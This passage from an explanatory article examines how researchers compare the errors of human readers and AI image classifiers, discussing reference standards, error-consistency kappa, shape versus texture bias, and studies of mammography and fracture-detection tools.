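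With follow-up, researchers wait, often for a year or more, to see whether the disease appears. This can reveal cancers that everyone missed. But it can't always show whether a cancer diagnosed later was visible in the original image, and researchers lose contact with some patients before follow-up ends.

Many studies have neither, so they ask experts to judge the same images. In a *majority vote*, several experts answer independently and the most common answer becomes the standard. In *adjudication*, the experts discuss the disputed cases until they agree, or one senior colleague decides.

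In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared a majority vote with adjudication by discussion. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, on a five-step scale. They worked independently, then discussed every image on which they differed. They eventually agreed that 210 of the 1,813 usable photographs showed at least moderate disease. Their majority vote had missed 25 of these, classifying 22 of the 25 as completely free of the disease.

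If the majority vote had been the reference standard, and a model had recognised those 25 cases, each would have counted as a false alarm. A researcher who examined these "errors" might have started looking for a spurious cue, even though the model had detected real disease.

Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and asked a retina specialist to explain each of the 193 cases where the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 were disputes over whether a mark was disease or an artifact, such as dust on the camera lens.

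Adjudication has weaknesses too. The specialists still had only the photographs, so they could not detect disease that leaves no visible trace, and a forceful panel member can persuade the others to accept a mistake.

### How a model can inherit its teachers' errors

A model trained on readers' labels can also learn their mistakes, because training has no other source for the right answer. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random slips, which nothing in the image predicts. Krause and colleagues found that the same lens defects and dust spots caused disagreements across many photographs. If the people who label the training images regularly mistake a certain dust spot for a microaneurysm, the model will match more labels by making the same mistake. If they also label the test images, that mistake will count as correct.

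Changing the reference standard can expose inherited errors. Krause and colleagues scored several models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, an older model had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against their adjudicated grades. A version that used sharper images scored 0.978 and 0.960, respectively. Inherited errors would produce such a drop, but the drop alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

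The final model scored 0.986 by either standard. Krause and colleagues trained it on more than 1.6 million images without adjudicated grades, and used just 3,737 images with adjudicated grades to choose settings such as image resolution. A model can therefore do well by a careful standard after learning from imperfect labels, as long as most of the errors in those labels have no consistent pattern.

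### When the adjudicator knows whose answer is whose

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a commercial AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans. The tool looks for nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer. In 546 scans (84%), the tool and the report differed in at least one respect, such as the number, size or location of the nodules. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed those 546 scans and agreed with the original report rather than the tool in all but two.

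The tool did very badly in this comparison, but the adjudicator was apparently not blinded. He had both the tool's output and the original report, and Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues mention no step to conceal which was which. He was also one of the paper's three authors. An adjudicator who knows which answer came from a colleague and which from a machine may favour the colleague's, especially when the two differ by only a millimetre or two.

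The radiologists who wrote the original reports had also seen the tool's output. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge this as incorporation bias, meaning that the tool being tested may have influenced the standard used to judge it. They note that this would tend to increase agreement, so the true disagreement could be greater. The adjudicator did not review the 104 scans on which the tool and the report agreed, so any nodule that both missed remained undetected.

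The study also lacks a human-human baseline because each scan had only one original report. We therefore can't tell how often a second radiologist would have differed from the first on at least one detail. It could be often, since a single small difference in size counted as a discrepancy. Counting only nodules that could affect the patient's care leaves 340 scans with a discrepancy. The paper generally defines these nodules as at least 6 mm across, but one of its illustrated examples measures 2 mm, so the boundary is unclear.

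A fairer design would have a second radiologist read each scan without the tool. The adjudicator would see all three descriptions in the same format and in random order, without being told their source. If he rejected the second radiologist's description nearly as often as the tool's, we would learn little about the tool from the 84%.

### Comparing the model with each reader

Researchers construct a human-human baseline by computing the same measure of agreement for every pair of readers and for the model with each reader. This invented example gives the error consistency among three readers and a model that have similar accuracy on 1,000 images.

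| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A** | | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| **Reader B** | 0.36 | | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| **Reader C** | 0.28 | 0.32 | | 0.30 |
| **Model** | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each reader has an average kappa of at least 0.30 with the other two, but the model's average with the readers is 0.10. The readers' mistakes are therefore more similar to each other's than to the model's, and a plausible explanation is that the model uses different features. If the readers' averages had also been about 0.10, the model would have differed from the radiologists no more than they differed from each other. Bootstrapping can estimate the uncertainty in this gap, but three readers are very few, and a fourth might agree with the others much less.

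If the readers also go through the images twice, each reader's agreement with themselves shows how much of the disagreement is within-reader variability. If this self-agreement were 0.35 in this example, the three readers would agree with each other almost as well as their own inconsistency allows.

Treating the readers' majority vote as "the human" puts the model at a disadvantage. Suppose three readers and a model are each right 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and all their mistakes are independent. The majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. Each reader will match it on 84% of images, but the model will match it on only 74%, because each reader's own vote helps decide the majority. A study that reported these figures would make the model look worse than every reader, even though all four are equally accurate and any two of them agree equally often.

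The comparison by Krause and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem, because the retina specialists had helped to decide the adjudicated grades they were scored against. The ophthalmologists are therefore the fairer comparison for the model. Krause and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa for graded scales, in which a two-step difference counts four times as much as a one-step difference. Against the adjudicated grades, the model scored 0.84, the ophthalmologists 0.80 to 0.84, and the retina specialists 0.80 to 0.91.

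By that measure the model resembles another ophthalmologist, but it made different kinds of mistakes. It detected 97% of cases with at least moderate disease, while each ophthalmologist detected 75% or 76%, and it had more false positives. Krause and colleagues attribute this to a deliberately low threshold, so it is not evidence that the model uses different features than the ophthalmologists do.

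A majority vote also hides whether the readers were unanimous or narrowly divided. Pauling and colleagues kept some of that information by looking for instances where at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI tool. They found 86, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them: 52 fractures that the tool missed and 24 false alarms. Such instances are more likely to reflect a difference between the features used by the tool and the radiologists than images that split the radiologists four to three. But the reference standard was the joint opinion of two other radiologists, so if the tool detected a real fracture that people can't see on an X-ray, it would have counted as a false alarm.

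Most published figures for inter-reader agreement can't serve as a baseline for error consistency, because they compare the readers' answers. Two accurate readers will often give the same answer because both are right. In the invented mammogram study, the reader and the model that used the hospital's name would have a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 for their answers, although their error consistency was 0. The baseline and the model's score therefore have to use the same formula.

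Agreement also depends on who the readers are. In the chest X-ray collection, Fleiss' kappa was 0.68 among second-year trainees and 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists. A group with many beginners will tend to produce a lower baseline, which makes it easier for a model to seem human. Agreement varies with the images too. People often fail on the same distorted photographs, but radiologists agree poorly with each other on mammograms where a reader and a model have already disagreed.

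## Do people and models fail on the same everyday images?

Pictures of cats, cars and chairs suit this kind of comparison well because almost anyone can label them, the correct label is rarely in doubt, and experimenters can blur or redraw the pictures until people start to make mistakes.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, they tested 16 convolutional networks, then the dominant type of image classifier. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighboring pixels. All 16 were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Ten people saw each test picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

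The pictures were silhouettes (black shapes with no inner detail), line drawings (only the edges), and conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. This table gives the range of accuracy in each experiment. An answer to a conflict image counts as right if it names the shape.

| Pictures | Number per person | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 160 | 64–85% | 24–56% |
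| Line drawings | 160 | 61–96% | 14–38% |
| Conflict images | 1,280 | 62–86% | 12–27% |

In all three experiments, the networks' mistakes overlapped with one another more than people's mistakes overlapped with other people's. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.79, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of quite different design. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and conflict images. It was higher for silhouettes, where the networks that did best on ImageNet also made the most human-like mistakes.

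Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. However, the two experiments with kappas near zero also have the largest gaps in accuracy, which limit how high kappa can be. For an average person and the best network, the highest possible kappa is below 0.2 in those two experiments, compared with about 0.6 for silhouettes, so the near-zero values are weak evidence of different strategies.

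Geirhos and colleagues also compared people and networks on ordinary photographs, where both were about 96% accurate and the ceiling did not limit the comparison. On these photographs, better networks were slightly less consistent with people. But the comparison had only two human observers, and at 96% accuracy there were few mistakes to compare.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made the conflict images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People usually name the shape in such images, but ResNet-50 scored this one 64% for "Indian elephant", and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

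For most mistakes, researchers can only guess which feature was responsible. In a conflict image, each feature corresponds to a different answer. If the image has a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, answering "cat" means relying on the shape, and answering "elephant" means relying on the texture. The *shape bias* of a person or network is the percentage of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture.

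On the conflict images, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33, while ResNet-50 had an average of 0.07 with people. ResNet-50 named the shape in only 18% of the pictures. If Geirhos and colleagues marked answers by shape when they computed kappa, as they did for accuracy, the highest kappa it could have reached with these ten people is about 0.12. The low kappa therefore mostly reflects how seldom the network answers by shape, and the labels it chose are better evidence about the feature it uses.

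A model can resemble the brain in other respects and still have this bias. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual areas of the primate brain, led a ranking of brain-like models at the time. Its kappa with people was also 0.07, but with ResNet-50 it was 0.71.

Changing the training images can shift the bias. The 2018 paper describes a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings. Texture no longer predicted the category, so the network learned to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues later measured how well the mistakes of such networks matched people's:

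| Shape bias | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| 21% | 0.07 |
| 35% | 0.10 |
| 81% | 0.20 |

This is much stronger evidence than a low kappa alone, because the experimenters changed which feature the network used and its mistakes became more like people's. Some of the increase may arise because a network that answers by shape gets more conflict images right, which raises the ceiling on its agreement with people. Even with a shape bias of 81%, the network's agreement with people was well below the human-human figure of 0.33.

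### Fifty-two models and their margins of error

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) then made a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred images and images with added noise, and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a laboratory. The participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, so the human results describe what people recognise at a glance.

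By then, the best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, but the two still made mistakes on different pictures. Most models still agreed with each other, including *self-supervised* models, which learn from images without labels. Training sets ranged from about one million to about one billion images, and models trained on more images often made more human-like mistakes.

Five of the models had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. The stronger this training, the higher the model's shape bias. But these models also became more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. A model can therefore prefer shape to texture, as people do, and still fail on images that people would recognize.

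The 2021 benchmark ranked models by their error consistency with people but gave no confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them in 2025 by bootstrapping the whole calculation, from single answers to the final average over the 17 sets. The main result, that people were more consistent with each other than any model was with people, still held. The ranking of models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it.

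Resampling left most of the order unchanged, though. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the ranking in each bootstrap sample using Kendall's tau, which the paper defines as the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average tau was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order, not 88% as the paper states. Models far apart in the ranking probably do differ, but neighbours may not.

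They found a similar problem in Brain-Score, which uses the same human data. Brain-Score is a public ranking of models by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. A version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. So claims that a new design makes slightly more human-like mistakes than an older one are often unsupported.

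Klein and colleagues also noticed that pairs of people usually had similar accuracy in these experiments, while a person and a model often did not. Human pairs would therefore tend to have higher kappas even if people and models used the same features. The gap between human pairs and human-model pairs has strong statistical support, but some of it may reflect differences in accuracy.

### Matching the difficulty of the pictures

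The 2021 data mix very different levels of distortion, from slight blur that leaves most objects recognisable to blur so heavy that nothing is recognisable. The settings for blur and noise are also on unrelated scales, so we can't directly compare their strengths. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* addresses this by scaling each distortion according to how much it lowers human accuracy.

The calculation starts by converting accuracy to a *logit*, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the share of correct answers. This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The score for each distortion is then

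(mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

Suppose people classify 90% of undistorted pictures correctly, a logit of 2.2, and their individual results have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logit scale. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 50%, a logit of 0, scores (0 − 2.2) / 0.3 = −7.3. In the data, one level of blur, one level of a filter that keeps only fine detail, and one level of local scrambling were about equally hard, although the pictures look very different.

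The paper applies this to 14 of the 17 sets and sorts the scores into groups with a statistical clustering method. Four groups fitted the scores best. They differ in how well people do, and the ranking of models changes between the two middle groups.

| Group | People's accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Not ranked |
| Near (mild distortion) | Moderately lower | Vision-language models and convolutional networks above vision transformers |
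| Far (severe distortion) | Much lower | Vision-language models and vision transformers above convolutional networks |
| Extreme | At chance | Excluded |

A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and, unlike a convolutional network, can combine information from distant patches in its first layer. The paper's introduction reverses the order of these two types, but its abstract, results and discussion match the table. The vision-language models are versions of CLIP, released in 2021, and BLIP, released in 2022.

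To rank the models, the paper averages each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divides by the same average for pairs of people. If people score 0.40 with each other and a model scores 0.20 with people, the model's ratio is 0.5. The division matters because people also agree less with each other as pictures get harder.

No model came close to the human baseline in either group. Convolutional networks fell furthest behind under severe distortion, where their error consistency with people approached zero for blur and noise. Vision transformers did better under severe distortion, especially on locally scrambled pictures, but made the least human-like mistakes under mild distortion despite their high accuracy. Pooling all levels of distortion would have hidden this reversal.

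People's mistakes are another reason for separating the distortion levels. Their typical confusions, such as which animals they mistook for which, depended more on how hard the pictures were than on the type of distortion. They tended to fail on the same pictures under mild distortion, probably those that were already slightly ambiguous, but their mistakes varied more from person to person under severe distortion.

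The human baseline comes from only four people for each level of distortion, which gives six pairs. The model types are also not cleanly separated, since EfficientNet, one of the nine "vision transformers", is a convolutional network. The CLIP models were trained on far more images than most of the others, so their lead may come from their training data instead of their use of language. The paper notes that it cannot separate the effects of design and training.

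### Does the gap come from different features?

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* concludes that people share more visual features with each other than with models, because one person's mistakes predict another person's better than they predict nearly any model's. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but unequal accuracy could produce some of the same pattern. The paper matches the pictures' difficulty for people but not for models. If a blur leaves people 50% accurate and a network 10%, their kappa cannot exceed 0.2 whatever features they use. Dividing by the human baseline doesn't correct for this, because the people in that baseline have similar accuracies.

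Convolutional networks perform well under mild distortion, but it is unclear why their mistakes resemble people's when the networks are known to favour texture. The paper suggests that shape and texture often go together. A photograph of a bear normally shows both its outline and its fur, and a smudge may spoil both. A person who looks for the outline and a network that looks for the fur could then fail on the same photograph. The paper also suggests that people may use more texture when the outline is harder to see, in which case the shared mistakes would come from a shared feature.

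The error scores alone aren't enough to choose between these explanations. Conflict images could help, since they separate shape from texture. An experimenter could blur them slightly and check whether people name the texture more often. If they did, that would support the second explanation.

An earlier dispute shows how the choice of pictures can make people and models seem to use different features. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) recounts an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. With the last small reduction, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.14 for computer vision models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the models lack.

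But they had chosen the crops at the exact point where people start to fail, so a large drop in human performance was almost guaranteed. In 2019, other researchers let a neural network select the crops, and the network's performance then dropped moderately while people's dropped only a little. Different features could still partly explain the original result, but the size of the gap depended on whether the crops were chosen to match people's limits or the network's. Setting distortion levels by human accuracy carries a similar risk, because at levels where people make a useful number of mistakes, a model may get nearly every image right or nearly every image wrong.

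### Hard for people, hard for machines

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead measured difficulty for both people and models. They used 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". Three people had labeled each picture, and their labels were right about 82% of the time. Thirteen models, trained on similar human labels for 40,000 other pictures, were right 85% to 90% of the time.

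Liu and colleagues sorted the pictures in two ways, by how confident a model was and by how many of the other models got them right. The models' accuracy rose steeply from the hardest pictures to the easiest, with a slope of 1.00 by either measure, while people's accuracy hardly changed, with slopes of 0.11 and 0.08. People were less accurate overall, but they did better than the models on pictures where the models had low confidence.

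Sorting the pictures by how long people took to label them or how much people disagreed gave a different result. People and models both did worse on the pictures that people found hard, perhaps because some of these contain too little information for anyone. Pictures that are hard only for models may contain information that people use and models don't. That would point to a difference in features, although the sorting doesn't identify which ones.

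Liu and colleagues also calculated how often at least one member of a pair was right, which lets us calculate error consistency. One model was right on 85.0% of pictures and one person on 81.9%, and at least one of them was right on 95.8%. Both were therefore wrong on 4.2%, compared with 2.7% expected by chance, so their kappa is about 0.10. That model and a second one were both wrong on 7.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.56. Models resembled each other even when they had learned from different people's labels or had different designs.

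The study doesn't establish that people resemble each other more than they resemble models. Liu and colleagues report that the pattern of agreement among models differs significantly from the pattern among people and from the pattern between people and models, but that the last two don't differ significantly from each other. The three people's majority vote was right on 91% of pictures, close to the 92% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes therefore can't have overlapped much either, perhaps because some were lapses of attention. Without a clear human-human baseline, a kappa of 0.10 between a person and a model is weak evidence about the features the model uses.

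### Multimodal models

Blur and noise have become poor tests for newer models, because the huge collections of web images used in training already contain them. *LAION-C* therefore uses six distortions that are more artificial. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures with similar colours, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, and 58 vision models classified the same kinds of pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept both text and images, classified a smaller selection.

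The best models matched or beat the best human observers in accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they failed on the same pictures as people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so this result also doesn't show how closely the mistakes of multimodal models from 2025 and 2026 match people's.

Some mistakes attributed to newer models may also be errors in the reference labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) re-examines 2,972 difficult ImageNet pictures on which GPT-4o seemed to do badly. For each picture, annotators saw four sets of labels in random order, without knowing their sources. The sets came from GPT-4o, another model, ImageNet, and trained annotators who had already corrected ImageNet's labels.

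On about half of the pictures, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, either as the only correct label or alongside the earlier correction. GPT-4o's measured accuracy rose from 34% to 55%. Seeing its answer may have made the annotators more willing to accept it. The pictures were also unusually difficult, so the figures don't apply to ImageNet as a whole.

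## Do medical experts and models miss different cases?

Radiologists and AI tools each catch some disease that the other misses. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, counted how often this happened among 454 women at a hospital in Seoul who had survived cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. Biopsies or surgery confirmed every cancer.

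Jung and colleagues took the radiologists' readings from the original hospital reports. They ran the same mammograms through Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a commercial AI tool that produces a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a heatmap of suspicious areas. They counted a cancer as found by the tool if the score was above 10 and the heatmap marked the cancer's location.

| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
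|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist found it** | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| **Radiologist missed it** | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| **Total** | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The AI found 59.7% of the cancers and the radiologists found 53.5%. Between them they found 309, or 68%.

The AI and the radiologists still made many of the same errors. They were both right or both wrong on 350 cancers, an observed agreement of 0.771. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected agreement would have been (0.597 × 0.535) + (0.403 × 0.465) = 0.507, so error consistency is (0.771 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.54. With unrelated errors, they would both have missed only about 85 cancers and together found the other 81%.

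The radiologists and the AI both missed so many cancers that, even with a kappa of 0.54, 104 cancers were detected by only one of them. The AI found 31% of the cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 21% of those that the AI missed.

The overlap is not good evidence that the two use the same features, because some of the 145 cancers that both missed may have been invisible on the mammograms. For cancers that showed on ultrasound or MRI but not on a mammogram, Jung and colleagues used the latest mammogram from the previous 12 months. If 100 of the 145 were invisible, kappa for the remaining 354 cancers would be about 0.27, and it would fall to about zero if 133 were invisible.

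Women whose earlier surgery had removed the tumour but kept the breast accounted for 68% of the cancers that only the radiologists found, and 41% of those that only the AI found. Jung and colleagues suggest that surgical scars may have caused the tool to miss cancers, since its developers did not design it for such patients. But scars are not the only possible explanation, because these women also had images of both breasts, while women who had lost a breast had images of only one.

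The AI also seemed to do better with invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of cancer that often looks faint on a mammogram. This type made up 8 of the 66 cancers that only the AI found, and 1 of the 38 that only the radiologists found. That is consistent with the AI detecting subtle patterns that people overlook, but the numbers are very small, and the overall difference in cancer types was not statistically significant.

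Jung and colleagues also ran the tool on the women's earlier mammograms. For 81 of the 271 cancers it found, the tool had marked the same site on an earlier image, a median of 13 months before diagnosis. This suggests that the tool sometimes responds to real disease before doctors diagnose it, although marking the correct location doesn't show which feature the tool used.

The radiologists could compare each mammogram with earlier ones and usually had an ultrasound scan too, while the tool analysed one examination at a time. This extra information, rather than a feature in the mammogram, may explain how the radiologists found some of the 38 cancers that only they found.

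### What the missed cancers looked like

In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) showed 26 discordant cancers to 14 radiologists from nine countries to find out what the cancers have in common. The study used the same Lunit tool and threshold of 10 as Jung and colleagues. The cancers came from earlier European studies in which 39 readers had judged 1,829 mammography examinations, 421 of them with cancer.

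The AI had missed 15 of the 26 cancers, and at least one human reader had missed each of the other 11. The 14 radiologists described each cancer without knowing whether the AI or a human reader had missed it.

| | Missed by AI (15 cancers) | Missed by a human reader (11 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Readings that found no visible lesion | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Readings that gave calcifications as the type of lesion | 18.1% | 27.3% |
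| Readings that found no calcifications at all | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Readings that called cancer "very likely" | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| Median estimate of the probability of cancer | 15% | 30% |

The cancers that people missed were larger than those the AI missed and tended to look more suspicious on review. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that human readers more often overlooked the lesion altogether, while the AI more often scored it too low. They also suggest that radiologists may dismiss some areas of calcification as harmless when the AI does not.

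These are reasonable hypotheses, but the study is too small to establish them. The percentages count readings, not cancers. Fourteen radiologists read each of the 11 cancers that people missed, for a total of 154 readings. They recorded calcifications as the lesion type in 42 of these, which could all have come from just three cancers.

The significance tests don't settle the question either, because neither the significant nor the non-significant results are reliable. The differences in "no visible lesion", "no calcifications" and the median probability were significant, while those in calcifications as the type of lesion and in "very likely" ratings were not. But van Winkel and colleagues compared two separate groups of cancers using tests designed for paired measurements, such as two readings of one cancer. The p-values also don't fit the percentages. Masses were almost equally common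 in the two groups (40.5% and 41.6%), with a p-value of 0.21, while "very likely" ratings differed far more (19.5% and 32.5%), with a p-value of 0.83. The larger difference should have the smaller p-value.

"Missed by a human reader" is also a loose description. Each examination had between 3 and 14 original readers, and a cancer could count as a human miss if only one of them missed it, even if 13 others caught it. That rule would probably produce far more than the 34 discordant cancers that van Winkel and colleagues initially selected from 421, so they may have used a stricter rule than the paper describes.

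The difference in size is the most striking result, but it also has problems. The source data did not record where each cancer was, so one radiologist measured whatever was at the spot that most of the 14 readers had marked, which could have been the wrong spot. The comparison also pooled measurements from two views of each breast, which makes the sample seem larger than it is. Finally, 10 of the 11 human misses came from one centre, in Padua, so the difference may reflect that centre's patients or images.

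The 14 radiologists barely agreed on how likely these lesions were to be malignant, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 for the cancers that the AI had missed and 0.05 for those that people had missed. If experts can't agree on how suspicious a lesion looks, their descriptions are weak evidence about which feature the first reader overlooked.

### Different patients, different readers

Even the same tool with the same threshold can make different kinds of errors in another study. Van Winkel and colleagues thought that the AI might have a slight advantage in dense breasts, where normal tissue can hide a tumour. By the tool's own density ratings, 8 of the 11 cancers that people missed were in dense breasts, compared with 5 of the 15 that the AI missed. In the Seoul study, by contrast, dense breasts accounted for 87% of the cancers that only the radiologists found and 76% of those that only the AI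 found. That difference was not significant, but it does not support the idea that the AI is better with dense breasts.

Disagreements were much more one-sided for the fracture tool that Pauling and colleagues tested on children with brittle bones. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 instances. They were right in 76 of these and missed only 3 fractures that the tool found. In 26 instances, all seven radiologists were right and the tool was wrong, but there were none in which the tool was right and all seven were wrong.

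Part of the contrast with Seoul comes from the method. Five or more radiologists who agree are less likely to be wrong than one radiologist, so the tool had fewer chances to be right when the radiologists were wrong. The patients probably mattered too, because bones that have broken and healed many times can look unusual, and the developers had not specifically trained the tool on children with this disease. In an earlier study of 478 other children, the tool had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%. In the children with brittle bones, these fell to 86% and 57% per examination.

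The pattern of disagreement also depends on the readers' experience. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Four were consultants (fully qualified specialists), four were senior residents in their last year of training, and nine were junior residents. The AI tool FxMammo analysed the same images. This table divides the readings where the radiologist and the AI disagreed by which of them was wrong and how.

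| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant readings | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| Reader missed a cancer, AI right | 49% | 57% | 60% |
| Reader raised a false alarm, AI right | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| AI missed a cancer, reader right | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| AI raised a false alarm, reader right | 25% | 22% | 22% |

The AI and the images were the same in all three columns, but cancers that the reader found and the AI missed made up about a fifth of consultants' disagreements with the AI and only about an eighth of junior residents'. A study that recruited only junior residents would therefore have made the AI look better. An error profile depends on the readers and patients as well as the model.

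These disagreements probably arose after the readers had seen the AI's output. The radiologists read every mammogram twice, first without the AI and then with it, and the paper doesn't specify which session the table describes. But the AI's sensitivity has to be the same for all three groups of readers, because it analysed the same 250 cancers. Combining the table with the readers' sensitivities from the session with AI gives 79.6% for the AI in every group, whereas using the session without AI gives 78%, 71% and 75%.

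If so, the table leaves out disagreements that the AI's advice resolved and may include some that the advice created. That makes it poor evidence about which features the radiologists would have used by themselves. Error consistency (kappa) on the cancers, calculated from the session with AI, is about 0.41 for consultants, 0.34 for senior residents and 0.38 for junior residents. Kappa alone would show little about how the balance of mistakes shifts with experience.

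### What does a gain from combining judgements prove?

If a reader and a model tend to make errors on different cases, a hospital may do better by combining their judgements. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a statistical model in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* to study what determines how well such combinations perform. It accounts for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. For example, a person might choose "fairly sure" from a short list, while a classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer.

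*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this approach. In its mathematical model, the human and the machine each have a score for every possible answer. The average score can differ between correct and incorrect answers, and individual scores vary around these averages. The model uses data to estimate the correlation, ρ (rho), between the human's variations and the machine's.

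A simplified case shows why ρ matters. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are equally good at separating cancers from harmless masses. On each party's scale of suspicion, cancers score d higher on average than harmless masses, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the two parties' scores leaves the difference d unchanged but reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + ρ)/2. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between cancers and harmless masses becomes

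combined separation = d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If d is 1.2 and the scores are normally distributed, the expert and the model each have an AUC of 0.80 alone. The average of their scores has an AUC of 0.88 if ρ is 0, and 0.84 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, averaging does not raise the AUC, because the second score only repeats the first.

A gain from averaging therefore proves that the radiologist's and the AI's errors are not perfectly correlated, but not that they use different features, because random variation can produce the same gain. In the earlier example, a reader always gets 600 of 1,000 images right and guesses on the other 400. If all 1,000 images show cancer, one reading finds 800 cancers. Two separate readings by the same reader find 900, because the second catches half of the 200 cancers that the first missed. This gain of ten percentage points is slightly more than the AI in Seoul gained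 from the radiologists' findings, even though the reader used the same features both times.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that groups of people can outperform their best member. A human-AI pair should therefore be compared with a pair of humans, just as error consistency needs a human-human baseline. Researchers could combine each radiologist's judgements with the AI's, and then with those of a second radiologist who is about as accurate as the AI. The gain from adding the AI would suggest that it uses different features only if it were larger than the gain from adding the second radiologist.

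The Seoul study can't provide this control because it had only one hospital report per mammogram. The Singapore study had several readers for every image, and its published counts give some indication of how often they differed. At least one of the four consultants disagreed with the AI on 145 patients, and together they produced 319 discordant readings. If all four had disagreed with the AI on more than 58 of these patients, the total would exceed 319, because each remaining patient had at least one discordant reading. So on at least 87 patients, at least one consultant agreed with the AI while another disagreed with it.

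A second consultant might have given the same answer as the AI for those patients. But if the consultants had already seen the AI's output, it may have influenced some of them to agree. Only readings made without the AI's output would show how often a second consultant could have replaced the AI.

Studies in which radiologists read with AI assistance also need a control. In the study of children with brittle bones, the radiologists' average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7% with the tool, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The tool alone reached only 74.8%, so they could not have achieved this by simply accepting its answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this kind of result as more compelling than one in which assistance only brings people closer to the accuracy of a better AI. However, all seven radiologists had seen the images before, which may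 also have improved their accuracy. Pauling and colleagues recommend that future studies include control radiologists who read the images twice without the tool.

The residents in Singapore are an example of the less compelling kind. With AI assistance, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for junior residents and from 0.85 to 0.88 for senior residents, although neither increase was statistically significant. The AI alone scored 0.93, so the residents would have had a higher AUC if they had adopted its scores. Such an improvement can come entirely from access to a better classifier, even if the residents add no information that the classifier lacks.

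### The cost in false alarms

The 68% figure for the women in Seoul counts a cancer as found if either the radiologist or the AI found it. A hospital that followed this rule would also have to investigate every false alarm from either one. Jung and colleagues tested the AI on 454 women without a recurrence, matched to the women with cancer by age and breast density. The AI raised 28 false alarms, and radiologists had read 25 of those mammograms as negative.

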